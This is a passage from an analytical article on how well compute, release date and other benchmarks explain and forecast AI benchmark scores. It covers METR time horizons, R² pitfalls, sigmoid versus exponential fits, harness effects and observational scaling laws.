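$$0.79 \times \log_{10} 1.1 = 0.03$$

The rest would appear in o1-high's residual as the equivalent of more than a 100-fold increase in compute. That factor is only a rough guide because the slope comes from a different test, but no plausible slope would eliminate the gap.

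Adding the missing operations to the total wouldn't help either, because increasing $C$ by 10% hardly changes $\log_{10} C$. Reasoning training needs its own term in the equation because each operation spent on it raised these scores far more than another operation of pretraining would have. Computation at the time of use also needs its own term. Comparing GPT-4o with o1-high can't isolate either coefficient, because both quantities changed together.

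The score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 10% to 71% over 8,000 steps of reinforcement learning, which used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining the base model. Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pretraining compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning compute that started at a tenth of pretraining compute would overtake it in about half a year. This component of the residual would therefore be small in a sample from 2023 and could be very large in one from 2026.

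Training compute records can also omit computation spent on other models, as with Nvidia's Minitron. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating training text with another model took about a quarter as much compute as pretraining. Reward models, which grade answers during reinforcement learning, must also be trained. Web search and other tools raise scores without additional training, so even a complete account of training compute would not explain their effect.

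### Test software, prompts and chance

A model's score also depends on the harness, the software that gives it the test and passes on its answers. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a system has to discover by playing. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two official harnesses. The model scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, at a cost of about $26,000, and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, at about $19,000 (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

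The harnesses differ in what the model retains during a game. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model selects. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long histories. OpenAI described the effect of these two settings on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026).

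The harness can affect a score more than reasoning effort does. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to none, 34 points above its score at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The article also criticizes a widely published comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* accepts results from either harness, so an analyst who collects scores without noting which was used could mistake a change of harness for progress.

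Such differences are systematic, but a fixed correction for each test method may not remove them. *No Second Run* tested successive versions of one model during training and found that the method that gave the highest score early on did not always do so later. Showing the answer options on ARC Challenge also favoured newer models over older ones.

Chance effects are much smaller in some settings. Wang and Heckel repeated their alignment with three random choices of the initial problem, and accuracy on MATH500 changed by less than 1%, compared with the 16% from changing the fine-tuning collection. Chance matters more on short tests such as AIME, which has only 30 questions a year, so one lucky answer adds 3.3 points.

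### Specialisation and the common component

A model can be above the fitted line on one benchmark and below it on another. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looks for patterns in such differences with principal component analysis, applied to the data behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method replaces a model's separate scores with weighted sums of the form

$$z = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_p x_p, \qquad w_1^2 + w_2^2 + \dots + w_p^2 = 1$$

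where $x_j$ is the model's score on benchmark $j$, measured from the average. It chooses the weights that make $z$ vary as much as possible across models. It then looks for another sum that varies as much as possible while having no correlation with the one already found, and so on. Each sum is a component, and its variance divided by the total variance of the scores is the share it captures.

Correlated benchmarks produce a large leading component. If $p$ benchmarks have equal variances and every pair has the same positive correlation $\rho$, the leading component captures a share of

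$$\frac{1 + (p - 1)\rho}{p}$$

With 30 benchmarks, this is 3% when $\rho$ is zero and 52% when $\rho$ is 0.5.

In Epoch's data, the leading component captures about half the variance. All its weights are positive, and the largest are fairly similar, so it behaves much like an average over the benchmarks. The next component is barely larger than expected from random data of the same size. It gives positive weight to tests of computer use and long tasks, and negative weight to video understanding and very hard mathematics. The five models that score highest on it are all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the five that score lowest are all from OpenAI. The remaining components are consistent with noise.

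These results depend partly on estimated scores, because principal component analysis needs a complete table and most models have taken only some of the tests. Epoch AI kept benchmarks created since 2023 and models with at least eight scores, took each model's best result across reasoning settings, and converted the scores to log-odds. It then filled each gap with an average of the five most similar models' scores, giving closer matches more weight. These estimates can't reveal a model's unexpected strengths or weaknesses, so they may exaggerate how closely the benchmarks agree. They could also exaggerate the Claude pattern, because the models most similar to a Claude model may well be other Claude models.

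Epoch AI offers two explanations for the common component, either of which would make scores rise together. On the "deep" reading, a single underlying ability determines performance on tasks that look unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. On the "contingent" reading, the skills are separate and need separate work, but developers improve them all at the same time because customers want all of them. The Claude pattern slightly favours the contingent reading, since Anthropic concentrated on programming and long tasks and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. Epoch regards this as weak evidence, and the borderline size of the Claude component is a good reason to agree.

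Neither reading implies that compute explains the scores, because the analysis doesn't use compute. It can show that scores rise and fall together, but not why. Ruan and colleagues use a component of this kind as their main capability measure, and they had to relate it to compute in a separate step. Suppose the common component captures half the total variance, and compute explains 60% of the variance in that component and nothing else. Compute then explains 30% of the total variance. The remaining 70% consists of the 50% outside the common component and 20% from models that are generally better or worse than their compute predicts.

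A method can also predict scores accurately without showing what caused them. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (2026) presents BenchPress, a method that estimates missing benchmark scores from known ones. It correctly orders 92.1% of model pairs whose scores on a benchmark differ by at least five points. This is useful for reducing testing, but the accuracy would be the same whether the common component came from better data or more compute.

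Some of the apparent specialisation among models comes from unequal preparation for the benchmarks. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 open models with up to 14 billion parameters on 24 benchmarks, before and after giving every model the same fine-tuning for each benchmark. They measured agreement between benchmarks using Kendall's τ, which is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks rank in the same order minus the share they rank in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76 after fine-tuning. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks disagreed on about 24% of model pairs before fine-tuning and 12% afterwards, so equal preparation removed about half the disagreement.

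The common component captured 86% of the variance after fine-tuning. This isn't directly comparable to Epoch's figure of about half, which comes from more powerful models and mostly harder tests. Still, it suggests that much of the apparent specialization in small open models comes from training for a particular kind of test.

### What better data could explain

Most of these components have causes that someone could record, although the obstacles differ.

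| Component | Data that would help explain it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Design and data | Architecture and composition of the training text | Many developers don't publish their data |
| Preparation | Scores after equal fine-tuning | Evaluators can rarely fine-tune proprietary models, and results depend on the material |
| Omitted compute | Separate figures for each stage of training, for helper models and for answering | Developers publish few of these figures |
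| Test set-up | Harness, prompt and reasoning setting for each score | Published scores often omit them |
| Specialisation | Training effort devoted to each skill | Outsiders mostly have to infer it from the scores |
| Chance | None for a single result | Repeated tests reduce only part of it |

Even perfect records would not explain the variation that is due to chance. Asking more questions and repeating them reduces the luck in testing, but it can't remove the luck in training, because a developer normally completes a frontier training run only once and nobody knows how a repeat would have turned out.

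Luck in testing probably accounts for very little of the 47% of variation that Mertens and colleagues leave unexplained. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so for a model with a rescaled score near 50%, the noise from a finite set of questions has a standard deviation of about 0.02 log-odds. The residuals among the main developers' models have a standard deviation of about 0.5 log-odds, so noise of that size would account for less than 1% of their variance. The noise is several times larger for models that score barely above guessing, but most of the residual variance must come from something else.

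Better records still wouldn't guarantee good estimates. Liu and colleagues studied 92 models with dozens of candidate features, excluding reasoning models and mixture-of-experts models. There are far fewer frontier models, and they tend to differ in data, preparation, reasoning training and test set-up all at once. A regression with a separate term for every difference could soon have as many terms as models, and R² would then generally reach 100% even if the terms were random numbers.

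## Capability plotted against release date

A trend model has one explanatory variable, the release date. The best-known example plots the time horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits almost perfectly. It comes from METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Kwa and colleagues, who introduced the plot, report an R² of at least 0.96, depending on the data and method. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) gives 0.98 for the main regression. By comparison, a regression on released models can have many explanatory terms and still leave about half the variance unexplained.

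The regressions by METR and by Mertens and colleagues don't show that date explains capability better than compute does, because they cover very different sets of models. METR's covers a dozen record-setting models on a logarithmic scale, while the other covers 809 models of very uneven quality.

### From test results to a trend line

METR's plot requires two fits. The first estimates a time horizon for each AI model. METR has skilled professionals attempt a set of software tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. The AI model then attempts each task several times, and METR counts every attempt as a success or a failure. A logistic curve relates success to task length:

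$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the chance of success on a task of length $t$, $h$ is the model's time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Kwa and colleagues found that the 80% horizon, the length of task a model completes 80% of the time, is four to six times shorter than the 50% horizon. A ratio of five implies a $\beta$ of about 0.6 log-odds per doubling of task length. A model with a 50% horizon of one hour should then succeed on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 65% of 30-minute tasks and 35% of two-hour tasks.

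These percentages are averages over tasks of a given length, and results on individual tasks vary widely. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated chart, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

The second fit is a straight line through the logarithms of the horizons. For the 12 frontier models from 2019 to 2025 that Kwa and colleagues used, the fitted horizon doubles every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days.

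### What raises R²

The R² of 0.98 is high mostly because the horizons span a wide range, nearly twelve doublings. If they are spread evenly over that range, the residual standard deviation is about 0.48 doublings, so a typical model's horizon is off the trend line by a factor of 1.4. With the same scatter, a trend covering only four doublings would have an R² of about 0.83.

Much of the range comes from a few early models. GPT-2's horizon of 2 seconds is more than seven doublings below the original GPT-4's 5.4 minutes. On the logarithmic scale, those doublings count as much as any seven later ones.

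Selection also raises R², because a model counts as frontier only if it beats the ones before it. Only 17 of the 33 models in METR's original data count as state of the art. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after GPT-5 but isn't among the frontier models that Ge and colleagues list, because its estimated horizon was 122 minutes, compared with 138 for GPT-5. The 95% intervals of the two estimates overlap almost entirely. A model is more likely to be included if its estimate happens to be too high and left out if it is too low.

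Sorting alone can produce a high R². If someone sorts twelve random numbers between 0 and 1 from lowest to highest and plots them against their rank, a straight line fits them with an R² of about 0.94 on average. METR's horizons have a higher R², so the straightness of their trend isn't just a product of sorting, but the right baseline for comparison is 0.94 rather than zero.

The small number of models matters less for R² than for the slope, which depends on a handful of points.

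Each model's horizon is much less certain than the tight fit suggests. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which switched to a larger set of tasks, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 320 minutes, with a 95% interval of 170 to 729. That interval spans 2.1 doublings, which corresponds to a standard error of about 0.5 doublings. That error is about as large as the scatter of all the models around the line.

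This is possible because the errors are highly correlated. Tasks that take people equally long can differ greatly in difficulty for AI models, and all the models attempt the same tasks. If METR happens to choose easy ones, it overestimates every model's horizon, and the whole line moves up without changing R². For this reason, Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the slope than in any particular model's horizon.

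The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain too. The larger suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR measured human times for only five of them. Apart from 66 very short software actions, the suite has 162 tasks, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) counts 96 of these with measured times. METR estimated the times for the others.

### Unrelated series that rise together

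Two series that both trend over time can produce a high R² even if they are unrelated. In *Why Do We Sometimes Get Nonsense-Correlations between Time-Series?* (1926), Udny Yule compared the death rate in England and Wales from 1866 to 1911 with the share of marriages that took place in the Church of England. Both fell over the period, and their correlation was 0.95, an R² of about 0.90.

The arithmetic is simple for two series that each follow a straight line over time, plus independent noise. In a large sample, the R² between them is the product of what each has with time:

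$$R^2_{xy} = R^2_{x,\text{time}} \times R^2_{y,\text{time}}$$

If the logarithm of time horizon has an R² of 0.98 with date, any other series that also has an R² of 0.98 with date will have an R² of about 0.96 with the logarithm of time horizon. That series could be the logarithm of training compute, or the logarithm of cinema ticket prices in a country with steady inflation. A high R² between horizon and compute would therefore not by itself be evidence that compute lengthens horizons.

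Granger and Newbold showed in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics* (1974) that the problem doesn't require a trend. They simulated pairs of independent random walks, in which each value equals the last one plus a random step, and regressed one walk on the other. The usual test at the 5% level found a relation about three-quarters of the time. The test assumes that the residuals are independent, but in these regressions neighbouring residuals are similar, so the data contain much less information than the number of observations suggests.

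METR's plot has the date itself on the horizontal axis, so the rise is real and can't be a chance correlation with a second series. However, developers build on earlier methods, so an unusually large gain in one model may carry over to its successors. In that case, the logarithm of the time horizon would behave more like a random walk with an upward drift than like a fixed line with noise around it. The next model would start from the new level, and the uncertainty would keep growing with the length of the forecast. With a fixed line, a model above the trend gives no reason to expect the next one to be above it too. Both processes can produce a nearly straight line over six years.

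### One plot, three doubling times

Even when a trend fits past data well, the forecast also depends on which part of that data is extrapolated. METR's January 2026 update gives three doubling times, depending on how far back the fitted data goes. The table applies them to Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of 320 minutes. The last column starts from the model's release in November 2025 and counts a working month as 167 hours, as Kwa and colleagues do.

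| Models released since | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Horizon after a year | Month-long horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196.5 days | 3.6× | 19 hours | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 130.8 days | 6.9× | 37 hours | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 88.6 days | 17× | 93 hours | February 2027 |

After one year, the longest forecast is nearly five times the shortest, though all three start from the same model and use the same kind of equation. Over long periods, the starting point matters less than the doubling time. Kwa and colleagues calculated that a month-long horizon would arrive 0.6 years later if o1's horizon were half as long as estimated, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time were twice as long.

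Shorter windows are more recent but contain few models. Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in their fit to 2024 and 2025 because it covered only seven frontier models. The choice of window also depends on why progress sped up. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on the forum LessWrong, predicts a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. Someone who accepts that explanation would use the recent doubling time for a short forecast and a longer doubling time for later years.

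The set of tasks also affects the recent trend. When METR replaced its 170 tasks with 228, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, which made the trend line steeper. The doubling time since 2019 stayed at about 196 days. METR hadn't retested the models from before 2023 and used their old estimates in both fits, which held the early end of the line in place.

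METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty. The 95% interval for the doubling time since 2023 is 129 to 211 days with the old task set and 107 to 161 days with the new one. The intervals overlap, which is expected because the two sets share most of their tasks.

Later fits give similar results. In *Old/New*, Poleg reports doubling times of about 188 days over the whole period and 129 days since 2023, using a METR results file that covers 26 models.

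Published error bands often include only part of this uncertainty. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) refits METR's trend twice, with data starting in 2019 and in 2023, and calculates a band for each fit by resampling the models 10,000 times. The bands show how much the forecast depends on which models are in the sample. They don't cover errors from METR's choice of tasks, and they can't cover the choice of starting date because each band is calculated for only one.

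### The sigmoid and its ceiling

Ge and colleagues argue that METR's data are also compatible with progress that levels off. They took 15 frontier models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and fitted an S-shaped curve to their horizons:

$$h = \gamma\,\sigma(\delta_1 \times \text{date} + \delta_2)$$

The constant $\gamma$ is the curve's ceiling. Growth in minutes per day is fastest at the inflection point, where the curve reaches half its ceiling, then slows. The new fit put the inflection at 6 June 2025, already in the past, whereas Kwa and colleagues had found no sign of a slowdown. The new fit's mean squared error was 27, versus 340 for METR's exponential. With horizons in minutes, those figures correspond to typical errors of about 5 and 18 minutes.

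The comparison strongly favours the sigmoid because Ge and colleagues minimised squared errors in minutes, while METR minimised squared errors in the logarithm of the horizon. A curve that gives twice the correct horizon for the original GPT-4 is off by 5.4 minutes, a squared error of 29. A curve that gives twice the correct horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR first put at 173 minutes, has a squared error of about 30,000. Measuring errors in minutes therefore favours whichever curve passes closest to the latest few models, even if it is off by a large factor for all the early ones.

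The sigmoid also has three constants, while the exponential has two, and Ge and colleagues measured the error of both curves on the data they used to fit them. They acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair and present a plateau as a plausible alternative, not a forecast.

The position of the inflection gives a rough estimate of the ceiling. In METR's original estimates, o3, released in April 2025, had a horizon of 94 minutes, and Grok 4, released in July, had a horizon of 109 minutes. A curve that fits these models closely must be near 100 minutes in early June, so its ceiling must be about twice that, or 200 minutes.

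Frontier models exceeded the ceiling soon after the preprint appeared on 9 February 2026. On 20 February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, with a horizon of about 12 hours according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). That is more than three times the ceiling. In May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview, estimated its horizon at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The change of task suite can't account for the gap, because the ceiling would be only about five hours even if it rose by 55%, as GPT-5's estimate did.

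The later measurements rule out this sigmoid but not a sigmoid with a higher ceiling. Far below its ceiling, a sigmoid is almost identical to an exponential. At a fraction $s$ of the ceiling, it has fallen short of the exponential it started on by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-s}$$

At 5% of its ceiling, a logistic curve is only about 5% below the exponential it follows early on. The gap doesn't reach a factor of 1.4, the typical scatter around METR's line, until the curve is at 29% of its ceiling. A plateau at ten times the current horizon would therefore be almost invisible in the data. METR rejects logistic fits because, when the data cover only the early part of the curve, small differences in the data can produce very different ceilings.

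Ge and colleagues also proposed a separate two-part model, in which the horizon is a product:

$$h = \gamma_1 \times \text{base} \times (1 + \gamma_2 \times \text{reasoning})$$

Both components are sigmoids over time, and the reasoning term applies only to models that reason before answering. On this account, pretraining drove progress until it levelled off, and then reasoning took over. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of such staggered sigmoids keeps rising roughly exponentially until the last one passes its inflection point. A long exponential trend could therefore come from several technologies that each level off, and it would end when no new one arrived.

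The fit puts the inflection point for base capability in November 2024 and for reasoning in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens. The values for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview come from before that date, so they don't test the predicted plateau, but they suggest that both curves were too low. A horizon of 173 minutes in November 2025 that doubles every seven months would reach just under four hours in February 2026, about a third of Opus 4.6's horizon.

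The plateau follows from the equation, because a product of sigmoids must level off. The data affect only its height and date. Ge and colleagues got a mean squared error of 2,875 when they used exponentials for the two components, compared with 204 for sigmoids, but these errors are also in minutes and mostly reflect the latest models.

Testing models from the second half of 2026 required longer tasks. In November, METR published results from a new set in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially. That counts against a plateau in mid-2026, at least for work that a program can check. Models did worse on tasks that require judgment. When METR had them design new AI evaluations,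 its staff considered none useful.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that extrapolated time horizons greatly overstate what AI can do in real research. He reports that the 80% horizon on actual work at OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. Both trends could be accurate for their own kind of task, and an R² calculated on one kind does not show how well a trend fits the other.

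### Whether a doubling always means the same

METR's method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes humans makes it harder for AI by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption with METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models.

They started from a version of METR's equation that gives all AI models the same $\beta$. Barry had tried it in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a METR research note from March 2026, and found that it predicted held-out results better than a version with a separate $\beta$ for each model. In the same month, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that pulls estimates away from extreme values. The correction lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% drop is about a third of a doubling, or one to two months of progress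 at the rates in the table above, so it changes the level of the trend much more than it affects the choice between slopes.

Nguyen and Fithian replaced the straight-line relation between the logarithm of human time and difficulty with a flexible curve $f$:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha_{\text{AI}} - \beta f(\log_2 t)$$

Here $\alpha_{\text{AI}}$ is the ability of a given AI model. The curve is the same for all AI models and can bend but never fall. It turned out to be nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to a straight line elsewhere, so tasks that take people half an hour are barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equally large on METR's plot.

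To check that the bend wasn't overfitting, they divided the 79 families of related tasks into five groups and predicted each group from a fit to the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, combining four scoring rules with three task weightings. The curve and a fuller model with a separate difficulty for each task both did better than the straight line on all 12. The improvement was concentrated in six AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, mostly from the GPT-4 era. For most individual AI models, it was too small to distinguish from zero.

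The fuller model also corrects for repeated attempts at the same task. If those attempts were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts should have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. Running an AI model six times on one task therefore gives much less information than running it once on each of six tasks.

The trend looks much the same without the straight-line assumption, even though the flat stretch covers nearly four of the roughly twelve doublings in the original plot. Some horizons moved outside METR's 95% intervals, but when Nguyen and Fithian plotted the ability values $\alpha_{\text{AI}}$ directly, without converting them to human time, they nearly reproduced METR's plot. After a rescaling with two constants, the R² between the abilities and the logarithms of METR's horizons was 0.996.

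Nguyen and Fithian's explanation is that ability depends on results across all the tasks, and the straight line is a good enough approximation over the whole suite. METR's trend can therefore be read as ability rising steadily with release date, even where the number of minutes is wrong. The 0.996 makes the agreement look stronger than it is, because both sets of values come from the same test results and cover a wide range, and the two constants were chosen to maximise the agreement. It is still good evidence that the steady rise isn't an artefact of the conversion to human time.

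The result doesn't extend to tasks longer than about 30 hours, where the suite stops. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could turn flat or steep beyond that point. If it flattened, a small gain in ability would look like an enormous gain in time horizon.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index doesn't measure capability by how long tasks take humans, so a straight line on its scale means only that the best score rises by the same number of points each year. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch AI found that the slope increased in April 2024. The best score had since risen by about 15 points a year, around 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year.

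R² is a poor tool for detecting a change in growth rate. Suppose an index rises by exactly 8 points a year in the first half of a period and by exactly 15 in the second. A single straight line fitted to the whole period still has an R² of 0.98, even though the growth rate nearly doubled, and a forecast from that line would soon be much too low.

A line with a bend always fits at least as well as a straight one, and choosing the date of the bend after seeing the data makes the bend seem more certain than it is. METR's shorter doubling times since 2023 and 2024 support a real acceleration, but many of the same models contribute to both measures. With data up to September 2026, Epoch put the rate since September 2024 at 14 points a year, with no sign of a further speed-up.

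After studying Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026, METR estimated that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as from March 2024 to October 2025 (Infobae, *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA*, 2026). The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and METR considered anything from 1.3 to 3 possible. It warned that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, which could exaggerate the gain, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow.

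Part of the disagreement comes from which models are in the fit. Anthropic's earlier estimate was 1.7, and METR's is higher because it includes models that Anthropic hadn't released. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone are compatible with a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate. A jump and a steeper slope can fit the same few points about equally well, but their forecasts diverge more every month. Unreleased models could help distinguish the two, but they have no release date, so an analyst has to plot them by some other date.

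## Forecasts checked against later models

When a jump and a steeper slope fit the same AI models equally well, an analyst can only choose between them by testing both on other models. An out-of-sample test uses models left out of the fit, either because they came out later or because the analyst set them aside beforehand.

The error on those models means little without something to compare it with. Missing a score by 3 points is poor if scores have barely moved since the forecast, and impressive if they have risen by 30. Forecasters therefore pick a simple baseline, such as "the best score won't change" or "it will keep rising at its recent rate", and calculate a skill score:

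$$\text{skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{error of the forecast}}{\text{error of the baseline}}$$

A perfect forecast has a skill of 1, and one that matches the baseline has a skill of 0. If the errors are sums of squares and the baseline is the average score of the new models, skill equals R² on those models. This R² can be negative, because a line fitted to old models may predict the new models' scores less accurately than their average does.

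A forecast also needs an interval. If someone predicts 60% and the result is 70%, the error could be due to bad luck or a bad method. If the forecaster gives 90% intervals, readers can check over a series of forecasts whether about nine in ten contain the result.

It also matters whether the new models have more compute than any model in the fit. For a straight-line scaling model with residual standard deviation $\sigma$, the uncertainty about a new model's score is

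$$s = \sigma \sqrt{1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x_0 - \bar{x})^2}{n \, \text{Var}(x)}}$$

where $x$ is $\log_{10} C$, $\bar{x}$ is its average over the $n$ models in the fit, and $x_0$ is its value for the new model. Take 30 models, a residual of 0.5 log-odds, and compute with a standard deviation of one tenfold step. Then $s$ is 0.51 in the middle of the sample and 0.58 three tenfold steps above it.

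The increase is small because the formula assumes that the line continues unchanged. In the regressions by Mertens and colleagues, the slope was 0.79 for all models but 0.47 for the larger half of the main developers' models. If the slope fell by the same 0.32 for the last two of the three steps, the prediction would be 0.64 log-odds too high, and the formula would not account for this error. Inside the observed range, a forecaster could have seen the bend in the results of models with similar compute.

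### Predicting a benchmark from other benchmarks

Owen measured forecast errors in *How Predictable Is Language Model Benchmark Performance?* (2024). Extrapolations to ten times the compute were off by an average of 6 percentage points on BIG-Bench Hard, which combines many reasoning tasks, and 18 points on individual BIG-Bench tasks. Errors on single tasks partly cancel in an average, so forecasts of general performance are more reliable than forecasts of one skill.

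Differences between model families also cause forecast errors. Qwen1.5 14B, Llama 2 70B and Falcon 180B all score between 69% and 70% on MMLU, but Falcon used about 11 times as much training compute as Qwen. A developer could predict almost nothing about the next family from a single line fitted to all three.

Ruan and colleagues introduced observational scaling laws in 2024 to get around this. They collected scores on eight benchmarks for 77 base models from 21 families and reduced them to three principal components, which together captured about 97% of the variance. The first component alone captured nearly 80%, compared with about half in Epoch AI's data. It is close to an average of all the benchmarks. The second gives more weight to mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflects programming.

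Their method then links compute to these components, and the components to a task of interest:

$$S = \theta_f \log C + \nu_f, \qquad \ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \alpha + \beta^{\top} S$$

Here $S$ is the list of a model's three component values and $y$ is its score on the task. The constants $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$ differ between families, but $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for all of them, so models from every family can be used to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$. This includes models whose training compute is undisclosed, such as GPT-4, because the right-hand equation doesn't contain compute.

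For the main test, Ruan and colleagues fitted the right-hand equation to 47 models with no more training compute than Llama 2 7B, then predicted the scores of 30 models with more. The largest, Llama 3 70B, had 75 times the cut-off compute. They chose tasks that earlier researchers had called emergent because scores stayed near the guessing level and then rose suddenly, such as unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For the arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cut-off to a quarter of its original value because too many of the smaller models could already do them well. Predictions from the components had much smaller squared errors than those from compute.

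They also predicted how well models would do as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. To test the predictions, they held out the top 10% of models on each of two agent benchmarks. These were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other. The predictions were close, but three results are too few to estimate a typical error.

Ruan and colleagues published their fitted equations in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 models released since, including Llama 3.1 405B. The components again predicted performance better than compute did, which is the best evidence against overfitting. The clearest miss was on GSM8K without step-by-step reasoning, where the new models' scores departed from the curve but still followed its general direction.

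These predictions require running the new model on the standard benchmarks and entering its scores into the equation, so they don't forecast when new models will appear or how good they will be. Ruan and colleagues added a clarification about this to their paper in July 2024. The need for scores also makes the comparison with compute uneven, because one method uses the new model's results on eight tests and the other uses only its training compute. Forecasting from a compute budget would also require $\theta_f$ and $\nu_f$, which nobody can estimate for a family that doesn't exist yet.

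Later work supports only part of the link to compute. Zhang and colleagues found that three components captured about 95% of the variance in their data, but that only the leading component's attainable values rose clearly with compute. Compute may therefore help forecast a model's general level but be of little use for forecasting its particular strengths.

### The attainable score at a given compute

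The curve from *Prescriptive Scaling*, which 98% of models with the same compute should fall below, avoids predicting individual models altogether. To test it on the next period's models, Zhang and colleagues divided the Open LLM Leaderboard into four periods, one up to June 2024 and then three quarters up to March 2025. The curve has the form

$$q(C) = y_0 + L\,\sigma(a + b \log_{10} C)$$

The constant $y_0$ is the curve's lowest level, and $y_0 + L$ is its highest. Because $b$ can't be negative, more compute never lowers the attainable score.

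They compared this curve with three alternatives, including a flat line that ignores compute. The results below are averages over six benchmarks and three pairs of periods. They calculated the calibration error by sorting the new models into bands of compute and measuring how far the share of models below the line was from 98% in each band. The quantile loss counts a model above the line much more heavily than one the same distance below it.

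| Method | Calibration error | Quantile loss (thousandths) | Skill against flat line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat line without compute | 3.6% | 6.23 | 0 |
| Separate level for each band | 2.8% | 5.00 | 0.20 |
| Flexible rising curve | 2.4% | 4.92 | 0.21 |
| S-shaped curve | 2.2% | 4.93 | 0.21 |

Nearly all the improvement in quantile loss comes from knowing roughly which band a model is in. The S-shaped curve adds little beyond that, although it has fewer constants than the flexible curve and is slightly better calibrated.

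The difference between 2.2% and 3.6% looks small partly because of how calibration error is calculated. Almost all small models score below a flat line, but even if every one does, the share below it is 100% instead of 98%, an error of only 2 points. Even a perfect curve would have an average error of about 1.5 points in a band with 50 models, because only one model should be above the line on average and the actual number varies by chance.

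The curves were stable on four of the six benchmarks. MATH Level 5 was the main exception, and scores on IFEval also moved, but less.

In a separate fit by model size and release date, the 98% level on MATH Level 5 for models with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro it rose from 15% to 52%. The rise on MMLU-Pro is compatible with a stable curve against compute, because models of the same size can use different amounts of training compute. For example, Llama 2 7B was trained on 2 trillion tokens, and the later Llama 3 8B on 15 trillion.

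All the figures in the table come from tests within the observed range of compute. Zhang and colleagues left out new models whose compute fell outside the range of the models in the fit, to avoid extrapolation. Their results show that the limit at a given compute changed little over a few months on most benchmarks. They don't show that the curve holds at higher compute, so a developer planning a run ten times larger than any in the data shouldn't expect an error of 2.2%.

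The periods also share many base models. The leaderboard had 113 models built on Llama 3 8B in the summer of 2024, 156 in the autumn and 197 in early 2025, all with nearly the same pretraining compute. Much of the test therefore measures whether developers got better at fine-tuning the same few base models. A harder check used models released after the leaderboard closed in March 2025, some of them from new families. The old curves stayed above the best of these models on most benchmarks, again with exceptions mainly on MATH Level 5.

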